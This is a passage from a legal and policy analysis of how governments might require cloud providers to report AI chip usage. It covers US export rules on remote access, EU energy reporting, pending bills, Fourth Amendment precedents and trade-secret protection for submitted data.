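The bureau acted without the bill in November 2026. Its interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Under the main test, as described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Each chip in the running example has a total of about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so about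 750 chips reach the threshold. The company renting 8,192 would be at nearly 11 times the threshold if it had its headquarters in Beijing.

The rule relies heavily on private companies sharing information with each other. If a data centre will not give its chip supplier information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The Stored Communications Act allows this exchange because the supplier is not a governmental entity. But a cloud provider covered by the Act would need a tenant's consent before the information could go to the bureau, for example in a licence application that names the tenant and its usage. The provider would have a good chance of getting consent, since without the licence the tenant might get no chips.

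US-headquartered recipients in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, can avoid a new licence requirement but must report every month. A recipient that reports its own chips and their location discloses nothing about its customers. If the bureau asked for each tenant's monthly usage, Salgado and Litt's objection would apply again.

The bureau can also issue subpoenas under the 2018 law, and these would satisfy section 2703. In principle, it could subpoena each large provider twice a year for the names, payment details and types of service of foreign customers who rented certain chips. That would come close to a standing report on customers' identities. But a court might find that such broad and repeated demands went beyond investigation, and even if it allowed them, the subpoenas would not cover utilization data.

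The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, has the broadest wording. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", a power Congress has to renew periodically. The October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of very large models and owners of large computing clusters. They would mostly have been reporting on themselves, so the Stored Communications Act hardly applied. For reports on cloud customers, the Defense Production Act has the same weakness as the emergency-powers statute, because it is older and more general than the Stored Communications Act and does not mention customer records held by computing services. A subpoena under section 705 would count as legal process, but it would reach only the records on the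 subpoena list.

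## Standing reporting duties and the limits courts have set

Congress could lift the Stored Communications Act's ban with another statute, but the reports would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts have applied it to regular reports by banks, rental platforms and scooter companies, but not yet to reports by cloud providers. Existing duties on data centres and chip suppliers raise fewer constitutional problems because they mostly concern buildings and hardware, and seldom the customers who rent the machines.

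### Energy reports in Europe

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that fills in its details cover data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators must report each site's energy and water use, waste heat, data traffic, and server and storage capacity by 15 May each year.

At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip machine, the 1,024 machines in the running example draw roughly 10 megawatts, 20 times the threshold. The operator doesn't have to name the company that rents them. But if that company is the only tenant, an official who knows the tenant's identity could use the site's computing energy to estimate how heavily the company used its chips. The Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The GDPR seldom matters here because the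 figures rarely relate to a person.

### Chip exports and the tenants behind them

US export rules require more direct reporting about some cloud customers. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and others of similar or lower performance. A supplier applying for a licence must describe the buyer's customer checks to the Bureau of Industry and Security and list any intended remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A Shanghai data centre planning to rent out its chips would therefore have to tell the supplier who its intended customers were.

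The list accompanies the licence application and contains no usage figures. The rule doesn't mention the Stored Communications Act, and any conflict would be slight, since the supplier is not reporting on its own cloud customers. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, but it may receive few lists. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has said it no longer sells H200 chips under these licences.

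The monthly reports under the November rule on remote access cover chips shipped to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and four other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. The exporter must report, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Katten's fuller account, although Katten says in one place that the recipient must.

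If a supplier shipped 8,192 chips to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, the supplier's report would cover the chips and the cloud company. It might also cover the cloud company's tenants, depending on what the bureau means by "additional end users". If tenants count, the cloud company would have to tell the supplier who they are.

Another report under the same rule names the customer. A data centre may give a company from a restricted country more than the threshold amount of computing power without a licence if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks products or content for users. In return, the supplier must tell the bureau who the customer is, how much processing performance it receives and what checks the supplier made. Of the US reports now in force, this is the closest to a usage report on a named customer, although it measures the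 capacity available to the customer rather than the hours used. Suppliers may be wary of relying on this exemption because, as Katten points out, the rule's preamble appears to require a licence after 90 days even for recommender systems.

Other data centres that already rented more than the threshold to such companies need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. Those that continue renting without one face "future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Katten advises operators to track the total compute allocated to each customer group across linked sites. Operators that follow this advice will have much of the data a government would want in a usage report.

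### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had supported before it issued the November rule, would settle much of the doubt about whether the 2018 export-control law covers remote access. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it would let the bureau license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The bill would not itself create a reporting scheme, but the law it amends already lets the bureau require records and other information from those it regulates, so the bureau could require usage reports by regulation. Cloud providers would then object, as they could to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, that the Stored Communications Act forbids the reports.

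The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The Senate has its own version, which IAPS's think-tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Neither version was law in mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported. The original 2025 text of one of them, the Chip Security Act, would have required exporters to tell the bureau if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three and will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

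The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI safety, would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Google would have to report on the models it trains, but not on those that customers train on its chips. In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

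A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A site that held only the example's 10-megawatt cluster would not have to report. No bill that has advanced in Congress appears to require cloud providers to report compute for each customer.

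| Measure | Who reports what | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 | Privacy or secrecy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Operators: energy, water, traffic, server capacity | EU database | In force | Site figures confidential |
| January 2026 export rule | Licence applicants: customer checks, intended remote users | Bureau of Industry and Security | In force | No privacy clause; export law limits publication |
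| November 2026 export rule | Suppliers: monthly shipments; customers using recommender systems | Bureau of Industry and Security | In force as an interim rule | Export law limits publication |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to later regulations | Bureau of Industry and Security | Passed by the House only | No known exception to the Stored Communications Act |
| Barragán–Beyer bill | Operators above 50 megawatts: environmental footprint | Environmental Protection Agency | Pending | Withholds confidential commercial information |

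Malaysia may soon impose a reporting duty too. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Bank reports and bank records

When someone challenges a report under the Fourth Amendment, a court asks whether the government conducted a search and, if so, whether the search was reasonable. Obtaining a record is a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The cloud provider or its customer could bring a challenge, but each only to protect its own privacy.

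The Supreme Court first considered a large programme of regular reports in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations required banks to keep extensive records and to report cash transactions over $10,000. The court held that making a bank keep records is not a search, because the government sees the records only through legal process. It also upheld the cash reports, because they covered only unusually large transactions and the bank, as a party to them, already had much of the information or would have collected it for its own purposes.

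The court didn't decide whether the reports violated depositors' rights, because the depositors hadn't shown that they made transactions large enough for a bank to report. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

Two years later, *United States v. Miller* dealt with a customer's rights. While investigating an illegal whiskey distillery, federal agents had used defective subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks. Miller lost because the court regarded the documents as the banks' business records and reasoned that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass information on. The rule that people generally have no Fourth Amendment claim over information they voluntarily give to a business became known as the **third-party doctrine**.

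### Phone locations and private files

The Supreme Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used court orders under the Stored Communications Act to obtain 127 days of records, with 12,898 location points, showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. By five votes to four, the court held that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It reasoned that the records revealed almost everywhere the suspect had been and that he had not meaningfully chosen to share them. The court left *Miller* in place for ordinary business records.

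In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to location records held by Google. Police investigating a credit-union robbery had obtained a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Google first supplied the data without names and later identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The court held that acquiring Chatrie's location data was a search. It rejected the government's arguments that a short period of data should not count and that Chatrie had given up any claim by letting Google collect the data.

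The vote was 6–3, according to *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026). Chatrie has not yet won, because the court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests*, a law-firm article in National Law Review, suggests that businesses can now contest broad demands for digital records more easily. That may be right, but the holding is about data on where a person has been, which the court again contrasted with bank records.

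The court thought location history had a stronger claim to protection than cell-tower records because Google's users consult it as a personal journal. It compared the history to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A federal appeals court had already required a warrant for stored emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The same reasoning protects a company's training data and checkpoints, so in practice an agency needs a warrant for them even where the Stored Communications Act requires less.

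### Hotel registers

A business can also object to handing over records about its customers. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room and payment method, keep the details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave hoteliers no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. A simple administrative subpoena would be enough, provided a hotelier who objected could take it to an administrative law judge. Nobody in the case disputed the duty to keep the register.

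The court has excused a few closely regulated industries from this requirement, and *Patel* lists four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Cloud computing has no comparable history of close regulation, and the court declined to add hotels, so it would probably not add data centres.

### Airbnb's monthly host lists

New York City's Local Law 146 of 2018 came much closer to a usage feed. The city wanted to find people who were illegally renting out whole apartments for short stays. Every month, platforms such as Airbnb and HomeAway would have had to send an enforcement office a record of each short-term rental in the city, including:

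- the address of the property
- the host's name, home address, telephone number and email address
- the listing's web address and whether the guest had the entire home
- the number of days rented
- the platform's fees and, if it collected the rent, the amount and details of the account that received it

For each listing it failed to report properly, a platform faced a fine of $1,500 or the fees it had earned from the listing in the previous year, whichever was more.

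Airbnb and HomeAway sued, and in January 2019 federal trial judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He held that the platforms had their own privacy interest in their customer records, as the hotels had in *Patel*. The records were commercially valuable, and each platform had reasons to keep them from competitors and to protect its hosts' trust.

Engelmayer then considered whether the demand was reasonable. The city wanted data on every host every month, indefinitely, including hosts it had no reason to suspect. He found no precedent for taking an industry's records on that scale without suspicion or a more tailored justification. The city argued that platforms could go to court before handing anything over, but that did not save the law, because a chance to object does little for a business when the law itself fixes an excessive demand in advance. *Airbnb* therefore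 suggests that a demand can fail even when the law provides prior review, the absence of which can be enough to defeat a demand under *Patel*.

The platforms did less well with their argument under the Stored Communications Act. The city had anticipated it by telling platforms to obtain their hosts' consent, which they could do by notifying hosts that continued use of the service meant agreement. Engelmayer accepted that this consent could bring the reports within the Act's exception, even though the city had ordered the platforms to seek it. The decision is therefore the best available support for a rule requiring cloud providers to write reporting clauses into their contracts. That support is fairly weak, because it comes from one trial judge at an early stage of a case that never reached an appeal.

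The parties settled in 2020. The city changed the reports from monthly to quarterly and left out many of the occasional rentals.

### Los Angeles scooters

Los Angeles required companies that rented out electric scooters to share location data as a condition of their permits. They had to report each trip's start and end points almost immediately and the full route within a day. The city received an identifier for the scooter but not the rider's name.

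Justin Sanchez, who rode the scooters, argued that someone could identify a rider by matching trips with a home or workplace. The federal appeals court for the western states assumed this was possible but ruled against him in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022). It found that riders knowingly give their location to the rental company, which needs to know where its scooters are to run the service and charge for it. The data also covered separate short trips on vehicles that many people used, so the city could not follow one person for months as the police had in *Carpenter*.

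*Chatrie* weakens this decision without clearly overturning it. The Supreme Court has now rejected the argument that a short period of phone data falls outside the Fourth Amendment, and it was not persuaded that users had volunteered the data. It also found a search even though names had been removed from the first batch. But a scooter's location is central to renting it, while a phone works without Google recording its movements.

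The two cases had different outcomes partly because different parties brought them. Airbnb and HomeAway defended their own business records, while Sanchez had to claim privacy in records held by someone else. A scooter company might have done better than Sanchez, though the city would have replied that the company accepted the condition when it took the permit.

### Chip-hours and utilization under the Fourth Amendment

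If Congress required cloud providers to report every customer's chip-hours to the Commerce Department each month, and amended the Stored Communications Act to permit it, a company renting 8,192 chips would probably lose a Fourth Amendment challenge. The provider counts chip-hours for billing, so the company's total is much like the bank records in *Miller*. It reveals the scale of a project, which may be commercially sensitive, but not anyone's movements or private life. The Supreme Court has also held since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals, and that agencies may require reports from them if the demand is lawful, reasonably definite and relevant.

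The provider would have a better case. A monthly list of all its customers, however small, looks much like the list New York demanded. A report limited to customers above 10^25 operations looks more like the $10,000 cash reports in *Shultz*, because it covers only unusually large users and draws on records the provider already has. Congress could make such a duty easier to defend by letting providers take objections to a neutral official before the deadline without risking a fine. It isn't settled whether *Patel* requires this for scheduled reports, which give a provider time to sue in advance, but it would place little burden on the government.

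Minute-by-minute utilization is harder to judge. Over the 60-day rental, 8,192 chips would produce about 708 million readings, which would show when the company saved checkpoints, how often its jobs failed and perhaps when it changed its training method. But the readings would track machines, and the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* was concerned with people's homes, doctors and associations. A court might well apply *Miller* to readings the provider took from the host for its own purposes.

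The company would have a stronger claim over readings that its own monitoring agent collects and that it stores in its own account. The company consults these readings to manage its work, as Google's users consult their location history, and they are customer content under the AWS and Google contracts. A court could reasonably treat them as the company's private papers and require a warrant.

The provider could also object to the amount of data. An average is enough to estimate operations, so the agency would have trouble explaining why it needed 708 million readings from one customer, especially if it suspected no one of wrongdoing.

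Some customers and data centre operators have no Fourth Amendment claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, because the owner had no substantial connection with the United States. A Malaysian company that operates its own data centre in Johor would probably have no claim either. An American provider could still invoke the amendment to protect its own records, whatever the nationality of its customers.

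The export reports are less open to legal challenge because suppliers send them to obtain a licence or avoid needing one. A supplier that dislikes the conditions can decline the sale, though a company whose products nearly all require licences has little practical choice.

### Trade secrets in government files

Once a provider sends a report, neither it nor the customer named in the report controls who sees it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers information about a company's operations and confidential statistical data, which should include unpublished chip-hours. It generally applies to federal officers and employees, so a private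 auditor under Avellar and Grunewald's plan would need a separate duty of secrecy.

A company can't sue for damages under the Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a business can ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing its information.

Journalists and competitors can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), arose when a South Dakota newspaper asked for individual shops' food-stamp sales. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The owner need not prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A reporting scheme should therefore include a written promise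 of confidentiality, since the court did not decide whether information qualifies without a promise.

A customer whose secrets appear in a cloud report may not get the chance to defend the exemption. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering releasing confidential commercial information normally notifies the business that submitted it. For a cloud report, that would be the provider, which might not tell the customer or care much about the customer's secrets. A reporting law could fix this by requiring notice to the customer as well.

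Reports under the export-control law have stronger protection. The law requires the Commerce Department to withhold information obtained through licensing and reporting requirements unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The department can't withhold this information from Congress if the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it. The committee may publish confidential submissions only if the full committee finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Committees could soon make such requests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales.

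The government may have to compensate a company if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data could be a taking of property if the manufacturer had submitted the data under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

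In the EU, Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes a duty of professional secrecy on the staff of EU institutions, even after they leave. The duty specifically includes information about businesses, their commercial relations and their costs. The EU's General Court has set three conditions for this protection: only a limited number of people know the information, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. Chip-hours for an unannounced model would probably meet these conditions, but the same figures might not several years later, because competitors could learn little from them. National law sets the secrecy rules for staff of member states' ministries.

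The EU's public-access rules also let institutions withhold documents if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. EU law presumes such an interest for information about emissions into the environment. A campaigner could use this presumption to seek data on a site's backup generators, which burn fuel on the premises. It would be harder to apply to grid electricity, because the emissions come from a power station elsewhere.
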